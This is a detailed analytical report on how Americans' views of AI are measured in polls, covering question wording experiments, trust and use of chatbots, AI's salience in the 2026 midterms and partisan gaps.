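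People are especially likely to choose a middle answer when the question is difficult. For *Americans are split on whether working alongside AI will protect jobs*, Verasight asked 1,000 people in December 2025 whether workers who become skilled with AI reduce the threat that AI will replace jobs. A third agreed, a third disagreed and 34% neither agreed nor disagreed. Most people have probably never considered the question. If a pollster removed the middle answer, the result would be a 50–50 split, but many of the answers would be opinions formed on the spot.

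### What people have in mind

In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the polling firm Second Raven tried to explain the contrast between Pew and Ipsos. On 30 October 2025 it put the Ipsos statement about benefits and drawbacks to 500 American adults. An AI interviewer then asked each of them what they had been picturing when they answered.

Most respondents were thinking of tools like ChatGPT. Others pictured virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical devices, and some imagined a futuristic AI unconnected with anything they used. However, favourable and unfavourable answers differed in whether people had considered anyone besides themselves.

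| What people considered | Share of sample | More benefits | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals, such as saving time | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or privacy | 36% | 31% | 39% |

The gap between 62% and 31% is far too large to be chance, even with only about 180 people in the smaller group. But it doesn't prove that thinking about society makes people more negative, because Second Raven didn't assign people to the two groups at random. The interviewer asked for reasons after people had given their answers, so their opinion of AI may have shaped the reasons they gave. Someone who already disliked AI might well cite unemployment or surveillance, while someone who liked it would mention the emails it had drafted.

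Pew's February 2026 survey doesn't have this problem, because everyone answered about both themselves and society. It also found more pessimism about society than about themselves, but the difference was much smaller. Some of Second Raven's gap is therefore probably real, and some probably comes from who ended up in which group. A simple experiment would settle the question by asking a random half of a sample to consider society before they answer and the other half to consider their own lives.

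Second Raven's overall result is a problem for its own account. It found a 30-point lead for benefits, with 50% agreeing with the statement and 20% disagreeing, and called this "familiar". Ipsos had found a 1-point lead, 42% to 41%. The wording was identical, so something else must explain the difference, such as a small opt-in sample, the answer options or the seven months between the surveys. Second Raven also didn't repeat Pew's question, so it can't show that people answering Pew were thinking about society, though that remains plausible.

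### Experiments with wording

When two pollsters get different results, differences in wording are never certain to be the cause, because their surveys also differ in other ways. A split-sample experiment removes most of that doubt by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question.

YouGov tested the effect of question wording in April 2023, after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing some large AI systems. Its original question mentioned the signatories and their fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% of respondents supported a pause. Critics objected that a question giving only one side's case was bound to get that answer, so YouGov divided a new sample of 1,000 people into three groups.

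| Wording | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Original wording, with the signatories' fears | 61% | 19% |
| The signatories' fears and their critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect here. But with about 330 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between groups is more than 7 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It does show that the one-sided wording did not create the majority for a pause.

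Support for a pause under the identical wording had fallen from 69% to 61% within days. That drop is larger than any difference between the three versions, and it is outside the margin of error. YouGov points out that it ran the first poll just after the letter's release. The order of questions had also changed. In the new poll, people answered the pause question after rating possible causes of human extinction, including AI, nuclear weapons, world war and an alien invasion. Rating AI as an extinction risk might be expected to increase support for a pause, but AI may have seemed less dangerous than the other threats.

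On 14 April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults about a pause on AI development, using its own, more balanced wording. It found 51% in support and 25% opposed. Within a single month, reputable pollsters found support ranging from 51% to 69%, though supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every poll.

Answers to YouGov's question about extinction were steadier. In the first poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In the second, YouGov let people say this was impossible, removed an earlier question about AI surpassing human intelligence and listed AI among nine possible causes. Again, 46% were concerned. But only 43% were concerned about human extinction when YouGov had not yet named any cause, while 66% were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone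 concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons is concerned about extinction. Naming a particular threat seems to make people more concerned by helping them to imagine it, which is a reason to be careful with any poll that asks how worrying a specific AI disaster is.

#### Changing the name of the technology

In a survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whether they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed, varying the term at random. The choice of term made no detectable difference to the answers.

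The choice of term may have made little difference partly because of the question. About 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots needed careful management, which left little room for wording to change the result. Zhang and Dafoe did find that terms affected what people understood. They showed people ten applications, from Google Search to driverless cars, and asked which ones used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, with the term chosen at random. The term changed people's answers for every application except social robots.

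They also asked whether automation and AI would create or destroy jobs, and varied whether the question specified the next 10, 20 or 50 years or no period. The answers were again about the same. The different periods that Gallup, Pew and Quinnipiac ask about are therefore probably not the main reason their figures on job losses differ.

Support fell when the question described a more powerful technology. On a five-point scale, Americans' average support for developing "high-level machine intelligence" was about a quarter of a point lower than their support for developing AI.

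#### Adding arguments and pictures

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested one-sentence arguments about AI on 1,936 members of a probability panel in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI, and a quarter read nothing more. The rest also read that some people say AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems", that it "could spell the end of humanity", or both. The researchers also showed some people pictures of virtual assistant logos and devices, friendly robots, or murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

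On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the frightening one and 2.50 among those who read neither. The difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was larger than chance would explain, but neither group differed clearly from the people who read no sentence. The pictures had no effect by themselves but did in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful sentence and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the frightening one.

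These shifts are small, even though mentioning the end of humanity is about as loaded as a question can get. But the experiment took place before ChatGPT was released, and Bingaman and colleagues point out that people encountered each argument only once, and briefly.

#### Describing AI as if it were human

Critics of AI coverage often object to words such as "thinks" and "decides" because they believe these words mislead readers about what the systems can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this language changes opinions. Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems, which suggest what to buy or watch. One version of the text stated that nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do",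 while another stated that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". The analysis included 815 people who had passed a comprehension test.

The researchers compared the human-like and plain versions on thirteen measures, including whether AI would replace workers, whether people might lose control of it and whether it was good for society. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on twelve measures and was inconclusive on the other.

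Another 97 of the 815 participants read unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterward, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. The articles didn't noticeably change what people thought about AI replacing workers or about who is to blame when AI causes harm.

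Hou and colleagues recruited from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so their participants don't represent the public. They also measured opinions only once after the reading, and repeated exposure might have a larger effect. Still, the result fits the other experiments. Swapping one word for another has had little effect when the subject stayed the same. People respond to the content of what they read, and a question of one or two sentences can't contain much. The larger differences between polls seem to come from what pollsters ask people to judge and which answers people can choose from.

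### The dispute over Blue Rose's questions

In spring 2026, polls by Blue Rose Research made news by showing that Americans wanted the government to put workers ahead of AI companies. The firm, led by the Democratic data analyst David Shor, reported them in a presentation, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). For the best-known question, it asked 6,594 people online on 11 March which of two aims should be the government's more important priority in managing AI.

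Respondents chose between two policies. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI with new jobs and basic benefits, even if that limits how much American technology companies can profit. The other was to give those companies incentives to keep innovating, so that America "outcompetes the rest of the world", even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Respondents preferred helping workers by 58% to 20%, and 22% weren't sure. Half of Donald Trump's voters and two-thirds of Kamala Harris's chose to help workers.

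*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacked the presentation as a Democratic campaign tool "wearing a white lab coat". Its main complaint is that the question offers a false choice. Both options assume that companies and workers are in conflict, which leaves no answer for people who believe workers can gain from technology that makes the economy more productive. The second option is also hard to choose, because choosing it means accepting the loss of American jobs, while choosing the first means accepting only lower profits for somebody else.

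This is a good objection, and it means the 58% doesn't show support for any particular policy. The objection would be stronger if ITIF had quoted the question in full. Its version of the second option omits the words about outcompeting the rest of the world, which are the option's main attraction, so the question looks more one-sided than it was.

Some of ITIF's other charges are weaker, including the claim that Blue Rose primed people with talk of a "rigged" economy before measuring their views. The question about a rigged economy was asked in a December 2025 survey, three months before the question about workers and companies, and it offered the alternative that things are "mostly fair". The presentation's commentary talks about a stacked deck, but there is no sign that respondents saw that commentary.

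ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying its most balanced finding, that 44% were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% pessimistic, while leading with the 69% who thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. But both results are on the same slide, under a heading that starts with the point that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF doesn't mention a third result on that slide. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact "on society as a whole", only 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic, with 29% not sure. ITIF calls the 44% to 41% result "actual public sentiment", but it is the more positive of the two answers about optimism.

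Optimism fell by 26 points between the two wordings, while pessimism barely changed. Favourable answers therefore seem to depend much more on wording than unfavourable ones do. This matches the comparison of Gallup with Quinnipiac, where "more good" gained most when people had no middle answer to choose.

ITIF's strongest criticism concerns the purpose of the work. The presentation ends with a chart of how much various videos increase support for Democrats and the script of a political advertisement, which claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF says no credible research supports that figure. Testing an advertisement gives readers a reason to ask why Blue Rose chose the earlier questions, though it doesn't make the answers false. Blue Rose has also polled on data centres for the campaign group America Is All In (*Research on AI Data Centers, Costs,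 & Pollution*, 2026). But Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) used the same firm to survey how people use AI, which suggests that its fieldwork is also useful to people who aren't campaigning.

ITIF has interests of its own. It argues that higher productivity is the way to lower the cost of living, even though this means technology will eliminate some jobs. It also says the poll should have been about how badly governments help displaced workers, and it has its own policy programme to promote on that subject. Blue Rose does not appear to have replied publicly.

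Another poll from the same week is a better check on the 58%. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters on 9–10 March whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might let countries like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% and strict regulation for 33%, while 23% were not sure. This question isn't neutral either, because it mentions a foreign rival on only one side. The more cautious answer led by 10 points here and by 38 in Blue Rose's poll. The two polls didn't ask about quite the same subject, but it seems safe to conclude that more Americans want AI companies restrained than want them left alone, though these results can't reliably show how many more.

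Others made the 58% sound more impressive when they repeated it. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, says in *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* that 58% of voters agree helping displaced workers should be the government's "top priority". Blue Rose had asked which of two priorities was more important, but the group doesn't mention the other one. Gizmodo described both options, but took the result to mean that the case for trickle-down economics had largely collapsed.

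### What a fixed wording can still show

Although the level of worry that a poll reports depends on the question, even a slanted question can accurately measure changes in worry if pollsters keep the wording fixed. Suppose the wording adds b percentage points to the true share of worried people, p, every time the question is asked. The readings in two years are then p₁ + b and p₂ + b. The difference between them is p₂ − p₁, so the effect of the wording cancels out. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy can still show whether someone has lost weight.

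Napolitan has repeatedly asked registered voters whether AI is good or bad, and in March 2026 each answer got 39%. NBC News polled registered voters at almost the same time and found a net score of −20, so the two questions give very different estimates of AI's popularity. But Napolitan's own results went from 35% good and 34% bad in June 2023 to 48% good and 28% bad in July 2025, before evening out by March 2026. The 20-point fall in the net score since July 2025 is well beyond the margin of error.

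Gallup's series shows the same dip in pessimism in 2025, though its question is different. Both series go back to 2023, and their agreement makes it much less likely that the dip is a quirk of Gallup's wording. It also makes it more likely that the polls that began in 2025 started in a year when opinion of AI was unusually favorable.

b cancels only if it stays the same, which requires the words to keep their meaning. Pew reworded its question after 2021, but even an unchanged question may come to refer to something else. Dreksler and colleagues describe AI as a "varied and shifting concept". In 2020, Bingaman and colleagues used the virtual assistants Siri and Alexa as examples of everyday AI. By October 2025, most of Second Raven's respondents thought of tools like ChatGPT when they thought of AI.

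People's idea of AI is also easy to change. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 250 people read a one-sentence definition of AI as something that finds patterns in large amounts of data. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding of AI had changed. The most effective definitions made people less inclined to think of AI as a conscious being. Years of news and daily use can presumably change people's understanding more than one sentence can.

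Second Raven's figures show how such a shift could look like a change of opinion. In its sample, 36% considered society, and 31% of them saw more benefits. Among the rest the figure was 62%. Together that makes 51%, or about the 50% it reported. Now suppose that, a year later, 60% consider society and both groups answer exactly as before. The overall figure becomes 0.6 × 31 + 0.4 × 62, or 43%. A pollster would report that approval of AI had dropped by 8 points, although nobody had changed their mind about what AI does for them or what it does to society. (The example assumes that people who start to consider society also adopt that group's views, which they might not.)

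With a drop like that, people would still be less favourable to whatever they now call AI, and politicians and companies would have to deal with that. But it wouldn't show that people had turned against any particular technology. To tell a change of opinion from a change in what people mean by "AI", pollsters could repeat questions about specific technologies, such as chatbots or driverless cars, or ask people every year what the term brings to mind. YouGov asked Britons this in 2023 and found that only 17% thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential, but one poll can't show a shift. The main American series have nothing comparable.

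The gap matters most for the jump in Pew's series between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew kept the same wording, but ChatGPT became famous during those months. Some Americans may have grown more worried about the technology they already had in mind, while others may have learned that "AI" now meant a machine that could write their reports and answered about that for the first time.

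## How worry about AI relates to using it, relying on it and voting on it

Many Americans who tell pollsters they worry about AI also use it. The two are compatible, because people can use a chatbot without depending on answers they believe are unreliable. Trust in AI's answers also hasn't fallen in the way people usually say it has. Commentators often treat worrying about AI and using it as a contradiction, however. When Quinnipiac University released its March 2026 poll, Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist there, called "the contradiction between use and trust of AI" striking.

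### How much use has grown

Laughlin reports that chatbot use among Morning Consult's respondents rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Those respondents were online volunteers, but surveys of a probability panel show nearly the same result. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in August 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) ran both of those surveys but changed the question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. If anything, the change should make the growth look smaller, because someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would say yes only to the old question.

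Use of AI for specific tasks has also grown. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who told Quinnipiac University that they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. The share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%, and the share who had used it to create images rose from 16% to 24%. The share who volunteered that they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%.

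Pollsters agree less about how many people use AI every day. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily chatbot use rose from 6% to 11% in two years, while Gottfried and colleagues put it at about a quarter of adults.

Use also fell in one survey, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The share of people who said they had used AI almost every day in the past month dropped from 22% in late winter 2026 to 16% in the summer, and the share who hadn't used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Both changes are larger than chance would usually produce. The end of the academic year may explain some of the drop, but daily use fell in every age group, including people over 65. The four-month decline did not reverse two years of growth, but it is a reason not to assume that use always rises.

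As use of AI grew, worry about it stayed flat in the surveys by Pew Research Center (2026), while Quinnipiac found a large rise in the share of people expecting harm from it.

### Trust in AI's answers

Quinnipiac's polls don't show a growing conflict between use and trust, because they found no fall in trust between April 2025 and March 2026. In both polls, about a fifth of adults thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time.

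AP-NORC (2026) found that trust had improved. The share of adults who were not very or not at all confident that information from chatbots or AI search results was reliable and factual fell from 64% in the summer of 2024 to 49% two years later. The 2026 survey's margin of error is 4.1 points. If the earlier survey was about as precise, the margin for the change is about 6 points, far less than the 15-point fall. Most of the gain was in the share who were "somewhat confident", which rose from 30% to 41%. Only 9% were very or extremely confident in 2026. These results are compatible with Quinnipiac's if most of the improvement came before April 2025, when Quinnipiac first asked its question.

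The same AP-NORC survey also found that worry about AI's effect on society had grown. In September 2025, 44% of adults expected AI to do more to hurt than to help society over the next ten years, and by the summer of 2026, 52% did. The share expecting AI to hurt them personally was 26% both times. Americans became more confident in AI's answers but more pessimistic about its effect on the country, and either change could accurately be described as a change in "trust in AI". The two trends aren't perfectly comparable, because the one for confidence starts in 2024 and the one for pessimism starts in 2025.

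Morning Consult found that more people "do not trust AI at all", but its question didn't specify a task. Respondents who fear for their jobs may well say they don't trust AI even if they think its answers are usually right, so the finding doesn't show whether more people doubt AI's answers.

### Why people use something they worry about

Some people use AI for information while doubting its accuracy. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 51% of adults had used AI for research, and 76% thought they could trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever. Those shares add up to 127%, so at least 27% of adults belong to both groups, which is more than half of those who had used AI for research.

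But most of the 76% chose "only some of the time", which is a sensible view of chatbots. A person can ask one for a list of books on the French Revolution, then look up the titles in a library catalogue and discard any that don't exist. Other uses hardly depend on accuracy. About half of chatbot users told Pew they use chatbots for fun, and nearly as many said they use them to create or edit images or videos.

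Checking the answers can't fully explain why people use AI they distrust, because many find checking hard. Only 20% of adults told AP-NORC that it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and 42% said it was difficult. Some users are presumably accepting answers they would rather have checked.

Worry about AI's effect on society is even easier to reconcile with using it. An office worker who stopped drafting reports with a chatbot would lose the time it saves, and would do almost nothing to prevent AI from eliminating office jobs or filling the internet with fake videos.

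In Pew's February 2026 survey, 61% of chatbot users said chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said chatbots hurt it. But in the same survey, adults who expected AI to have a negative effect on society outnumbered those who expected a positive one by more than two to one.

Some people use AI because they have to. Among employed adults, 31% told Rutgers researchers that their job requires it, so their use of AI doesn't show that they approve of it.

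### Where people would rely on AI

Letting AI make a decision requires more trust than asking it a question. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people whether they would ever trust AI with important decisions in their own lives.

| Answer | August 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, it will | 13% | 13% |
| No, it will not | 63% | 54% |
| Not sure | 23% | 33% |

The fall in "no" is far too large to be chance. On balance, people moved from "no" to being unsure, and the share expressing trust did not rise. The question is partly about what AI will "ever" become, so someone who had watched chatbots improve for a year might stop ruling out a trustworthy one without trusting any that exist. In the same two surveys, the share of people wanting more control over how AI is used in their lives rose from 55% to 61%, so the fall in "no" wasn't a sign that people had become relaxed about AI.

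Acceptance also depends on the task. In June 2025, 74% of adults thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 66% thought it should in developing new medicines. The share was 27% for making decisions about governing the country and 11% for advising people about their faith in God.

The Rutgers monitor's summer 2026 survey covered the use of AI in decisions that affect individuals: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each one, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. More would accept AI as an assistant, 34% in hiring and 26% in parole. Between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involvement, depending on the decision.

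These figures come from an opt-in sample of 5,154 people, 72% of whom had used at least one major AI tool. If people who volunteer for surveys are more comfortable with technology than average, the figures may understate how many Americans want AI kept out of these decisions.

People can want a human involved without distrusting AI. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81% wanted both to read their scans, 14% wanted only the human and 3% only the AI. Brian O'Neill, another computer scientist at the university, interpreted this as low trust. But the question didn't say that the AI was more accurate than the two together. A patient who thinks a doctor might catch some of the AI's mistakes has a good reason to want both, however much they trust the AI.

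### Whether users are more trusting

People who use AI more often are more likely to trust its information. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,090 adults from a probability panel. Among those who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it.

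In its two 2026 surveys, Annenberg asked whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative, but didn't ask about trust in this sense.

| Use of AI in the past month | Negative, Feb.–Mar. | Negative, June–July | Positive, Feb.–Mar. | Positive, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 46% | 54% | 11% | 9% |
| Once or twice, or a few times | 47% | 40% | 15% | 14% |
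| Many times, or almost every day | 34% | 29% | 23% | 29% |

Heavy users were clearly less pessimistic than non-users in both surveys, though even they were at best evenly divided. The table doesn't establish that non-users turned against AI while everyone else warmed to it. The 8-point rise among non-users could easily be chance, because there were only 195 of them in the first survey and 253 in the second. The groups also contained different people each time, because anyone who stopped using AI between the surveys moved into the "never" row.

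Heavy users of AI are more hopeful than non-users about what it can help people do, but about as likely to expect it to harm jobs and privacy. In the summer survey, 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs, and 69% and 68% expected a negative effect on personal privacy. On education, only 31% of heavy users expected a negative effect, against 49% of non-users. The widest gap was over medical research in the earlier survey, where 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users expected a positive effect.

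NORC concludes from its figures that familiarity "appears to build confidence". That may be true, but interviewing people only once can't show it, because people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it. In Pew's survey, 45% of people who don't use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason. People who catch a chatbot inventing things may also stop using it, leaving the more satisfied people as users.

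Education, or the office jobs that graduates tend to have, could also explain part of the link between using AI and trusting it. In NORC's survey, 78% of people with a bachelor's degree used AI in their personal lives and 61% trusted its information at least somewhat. Among people with no more than a high school education, the figures were 50% and 41%.

Worry about AI won't necessarily fade as more people try it. NORC found that 65% of people who had never used AI expected it to make society worse, as did 63% of occasional users. The share was much lower among weekly users (47%) and daily users (31%). If most new users open a chatbot only now and then, the national figure would hardly change, even if frequent use did make people more optimistic. Frequent use also doesn't always go with less worry. In the Rutgers sample, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half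 of all respondents. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, but don't view it more favourably.

Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in both waves, so it could check whether those who began to use AI more also became less pessimistic, but its topline report doesn't include that comparison. Researchers could test this better with an experiment, giving a random half of a group of non-users several months' access to a good chatbot, with some help using it, and then comparing the two halves.

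### How much AI mattered to voters in 2026

Someone can worry about AI and still care much more about the price of food. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. Neither the concerned-or-excited question nor questions about harm and good measure salience.

AI was a low priority for voters in the November 2026 midterm elections. The day before the vote, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey. On election day, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, found that about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

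A post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, gave an even lower figure. The firm's founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that AI data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, were a major factor for over half of voters. The gap between this and Cygnal's 1% probably comes mostly from the type of question. Other issues mattered more than data centres in the CBS poll, so voters must have been able to call several issues major factors. In Cygnal's survey, choosing AI apparently meant passing over the economy and every other issue. A voter who cared about ten issues, with data centres eighth, would count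 towards CBS's figure but not Cygnal's.

Opposition to a data centre also needn't involve any worry about AI. When Quinnipiac offered opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Annenberg found that opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between its two surveys, while expectations of AI's effect on the country didn't get measurably worse. By the summer, 60% of heavy AI users and 64% of non-users were opposed. Much of this opposition seems to be recent. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Heatmap poll from September 2025 in which the public was evenly split.

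Opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests that Mills describes. These results are stronger evidence than poll answers because people voted. But such measures tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organised, so the results can't be generalised to the whole country. A local measure also lets people vote against a data centre without giving up anything else they want, whereas in a vote for Congress they have to weigh every issue at once.

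CBS's exit polls show that data centres mattered little to many people's choice of candidate. Most Republicans opposed having one in their area, yet Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. CBS also reports that the opposition benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted for them. But Democrats were more opposed to data centres to begin with, so many of those voters would probably have chosen a Democrat anyway.

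AI may have more influence on voters than its low ranking suggests. A voter who feared losing a job to AI, or who blamed a data centre for a higher electricity bill, could have answered "the economy". At the *Newsweek* event that Mills reports on, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control. An adviser's impressions aren't a survey, but a list of issues could easily miss a complaint that vague.

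Transformer, an AI policy publication, took a similar view of the results in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). It said AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring AI safety did well, and thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Neither forecast requires AI to have decided many votes. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, so politicians can expect most voters to approve of action against the industry even if very few voted because of it.

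## How Republicans and Democrats differ, and how that has changed

Until at least 2023, Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did. By June 2025 the parties were level when Pew asked whether people were more concerned or excited about AI, and in September 2026 other pollsters found Democrats clearly more worried. The table shows the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, who told Pew they were more concerned than excited.

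| Survey | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| July–August 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans +13 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats +1 |

The 2021 figures come from Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022). The 2025 figures come from a later Pew article on the two parties. The Republican figure for 2023 appears in a news report on that article, Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* (2025).

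Worry about AI rose almost equally in both parties between 2021 and 2023, by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the jump that followed ChatGPT's release was not a partisan reaction. After 2023, worry fell 9 points among Republicans and rose 5 among Democrats. If the two groups are about the same size, those changes average out to a fall of 2 points, matching the change in Pew's national figure from 52% to 50%.

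Both changes are too large to be chance. Pew Research Center surveyed 11,201 adults in 2023 (*Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*) and 5,023 in 2025. If each party makes up a little under half of each sample, the margin of error for a change within one party is about 3 points. By 2025 the parties also nearly matched on the other answers, with 39% of each equally concerned and excited, and 11% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats more excited than concerned.

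Some of the change may come from people switching parties rather than changing their minds about AI. Donald Trump won the presidency between 2023 and 2025 with some new supporters, so the makeup of the Republican group changed somewhat. If the new supporters were less worried about AI than the average Republican, worry among Republicans would fall without anyone becoming less worried. Pew could check this by grouping its panel members by the party they supported in 2023.

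It is also unclear why Republicans worried more in the first place. Their views of the algorithms that social media companies use to find false information may be part of the reason. In Pew's 2021 survey, Republicans viewed these algorithms more negatively than Democrats did, and most of the public thought the algorithms were leading to the censorship of political views. Republicans who connected AI with deleted posts had a reason for concern that few Democrats shared. That reason would have mattered less once people mainly associated "AI" with chatbots, though Pew didn't test this.

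Pew's article on its June 2026 survey gives results by age but not by party. The national figure, 52% more concerned than excited about AI, doesn't show whether the parties differ. It could result from 52% of each party being more concerned, or from 60% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans.

### Wider gaps on other questions

A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 supports Pew's finding that the parties were level that year. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans put AI in the top two categories of risk for society, and calls AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". Views of its benefits were also close, with 27% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans choosing the top two categories. (The report's summary gives the share of Republicans who saw AI as at least somewhat beneficial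 as 84%, but its table gives 76%, the same as for Democrats.) The survey asked about risks and benefits separately, so the match between the parties in 2025 can't be a result of Pew's middle option.

Less than a year later, two polls found wide gaps between the parties. The AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September 2026 asked 2,140 members of a probability panel about the pace of AI development in the United States. Overall, 64% thought it was too fast, about a quarter thought it was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious.

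The party gaps in these polls are 22 and 24 points, compared with 1 point in Pew's survey. The parties may have moved apart in the fifteen months between them, or the new questions may divide the parties more than Pew's does. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026 helps distinguish between these explanations because the same people answered many questions at the same time.

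| Answer, June–July 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Negative for personal privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Negative for the accuracy of online news | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Negative for education | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Negative for jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Negative for the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
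| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |

The gap between the parties ranges from 5 to 22 points within one survey, depending on the question, so the choice of question alone could account for nearly all of the difference between Pew and AP-NORC. The 5-point gap in overall pessimism could be due to chance, since the margin of error for comparing the parties is about 7 points. In the same survey, 22% of Republicans expected a positive impact, compared with 15% of Democrats, a difference slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

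AP-NORC's question about AI's pace is probably more similar to Annenberg's question about regulation than to its question about overall impact, because someone who thinks AI is developing too fast is likely to want a slowdown, which is a policy view. The party gap on Annenberg's regulation question was 22 points in the summer and 24 in late winter, so the parties could have differed by 22 points on AI's pace well before September.

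YouGov's gap is harder to attribute to the wording of its question. Its "very serious" answer picks out people with strong feelings, so it could reveal a party difference that Pew's question missed. But Annenberg also offered a strong answer, and the parties hardly differed on it, with 22% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans expecting a "very negative" impact. YouGov reports independents separately, which may have widened its gap by leaving only the more committed partisans in each party.

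The date may matter more for YouGov's result, because YouGov interviewed people during the September argument over slowing AI down, in which the president took a side. The parties showed little sign of drifting apart before then, since the gap between them in overall pessimism in Annenberg's surveys went from 7 points in late winter to 5 in the summer. Differences in the questions asked seem to explain most of the contrast between Pew's and AP-NORC's results, while a real divergence between the parties in September could explain part of the contrast with YouGov's. Pew could settle the matter by asking its old question again and publishing the answers by party.

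### Signals from the president

One explanation for the change since 2023 is that voters have formed their opinions from their party leaders' signals, which political scientists call "party cues." Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Fortune reports that he has pushed back against slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Among people with no firm view of AI, his position might make Republicans more favorable and Democrats more wary.

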